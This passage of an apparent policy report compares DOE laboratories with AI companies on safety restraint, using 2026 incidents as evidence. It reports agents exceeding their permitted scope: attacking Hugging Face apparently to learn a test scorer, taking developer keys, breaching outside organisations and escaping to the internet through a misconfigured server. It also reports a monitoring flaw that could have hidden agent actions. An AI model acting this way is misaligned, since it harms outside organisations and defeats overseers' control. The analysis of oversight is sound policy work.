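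There is also some evidence that public bodies follow safety rules less well than private ones. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared how well government-owned and private facilities in the United States complied with clean air and drinking water laws. The sample included more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, according to the Cato Institute. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely to break the air rules, and regulators were less likely to penalise public facilities that broke the law. Konisky and Teodoro suggest that the usual enforcement tools may work less well on governments. A fine on a public facility comes out of a public budget rather than a company's profits, and a town can't easily close its only water utility.

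David Konisky called this "pretty good evidence" in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), but the evidence applies only loosely to the laboratories. Contractors run 16 of the 17, and DOE can replace them. Water utilities also follow detailed rules that have no equivalent for training runs. The study is a good reason to doubt that public ownership makes an organisation careful, but it doesn't show how a laboratory would behave with an AI model.

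### How the companies behaved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, mainly, it appears, to learn how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents had probably carried it out.

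Other OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that some found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Neither case appears to have exposed anything secret. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

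In a similar case, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These cases fit the market argument poorly. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's intrusions happened during tests, where no customer could have noticed them, and the victims were outsiders. Customers could react only after the companies or their victims disclosed what happened.

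Competition had already led Anthropic to weaken one promise. In February, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the case for the laboratories, since Argonne wouldn't lose customers to OpenAI by pausing.

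Yet the companies did pause. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped training its latest models twice in three months. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Companies can therefore show restraint despite competition, even with a great deal of revenue at stake. But customers weren't the only reason for it, because the training pauses came after agents had already gone beyond their permitted limits, and lawmakers and outside experts were pressing the companies to slow down.

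It is unclear whether DOE has ever delayed or withheld an AI model because of a safety test. The known delays to AuroraGPT came from unstable runs and failing hardware. The closest precedent is the pause in plutonium work at Los Alamos in 2013, when a director accepted years of delay for safety. The laboratories' willingness to withhold a dangerous model is untested, because the language models they have finished are much weaker than ones anyone can download.

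### An agent leaves its network

In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI found a misconfigured server and used it to reach the open internet. Suppose the same thing happened at Argonne, with an agent that the laboratory was training on its own supercomputer.

OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and later tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. But in a review earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

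At Argonne, the network security staff would probably see the strange traffic first, though this is an inference. The Genesis Mission's slides recommend monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent, but that recommendation is for agents that control physical equipment, and it isn't binding.

OpenAI's management could stop everything at once, and it used that power to halt both reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and internal use of the company's frontier models. The company's account of what happened is public.

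The people running the job at Argonne could cancel it, and the computing centre presumably could too. The operating contract also lets a federal contracting officer stop work that poses an imminent danger. These powers over dangerous work are documented, but their application to an agent on the internet is an inference. Argonne's director has no authority over the other laboratories, so if Oak Ridge were training a similar agent, DOE headquarters would have to tell Oak Ridge's contractor to stop.

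**Who must be told?** OpenAI warned the agencies involved in the summer incidents, but the public apparently didn't learn of the September escape for several days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. Condon's report of the pause appeared on 26 September. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it isn't clear that brief internet access would count.

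Argonne would almost certainly report the escape to DOE as a security breach. This is also an inference, because the incident rule in DOE's generative AI policy doesn't apply to research. The laboratory would have good reason to warn the owners of any outside computers the agent had entered. DOE would probably decide whether the public heard about it.

Pausing this training for 11 days slowed OpenAI's progress on its next model while competitors kept working. OpenAI used the time to let teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the pause also made other people's systems safer.

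If Argonne stopped a 512-node run for 11 days, it would free about 135,000 node-hours, which the computing centre could give to other scientists. Stopping a run on all of Aurora for the same period would free about 2.8 million, more than twice the largest Aurora award among the 2026 highlights. Neither pause would automatically reduce the laboratory's budget or the contractor's fee. The consequences would mostly be political and would depend on who was waiting for the result. A director could easily stop an ordinary research run, but would find it much harder to stop one that DOE had promised to show to Congress the following week.
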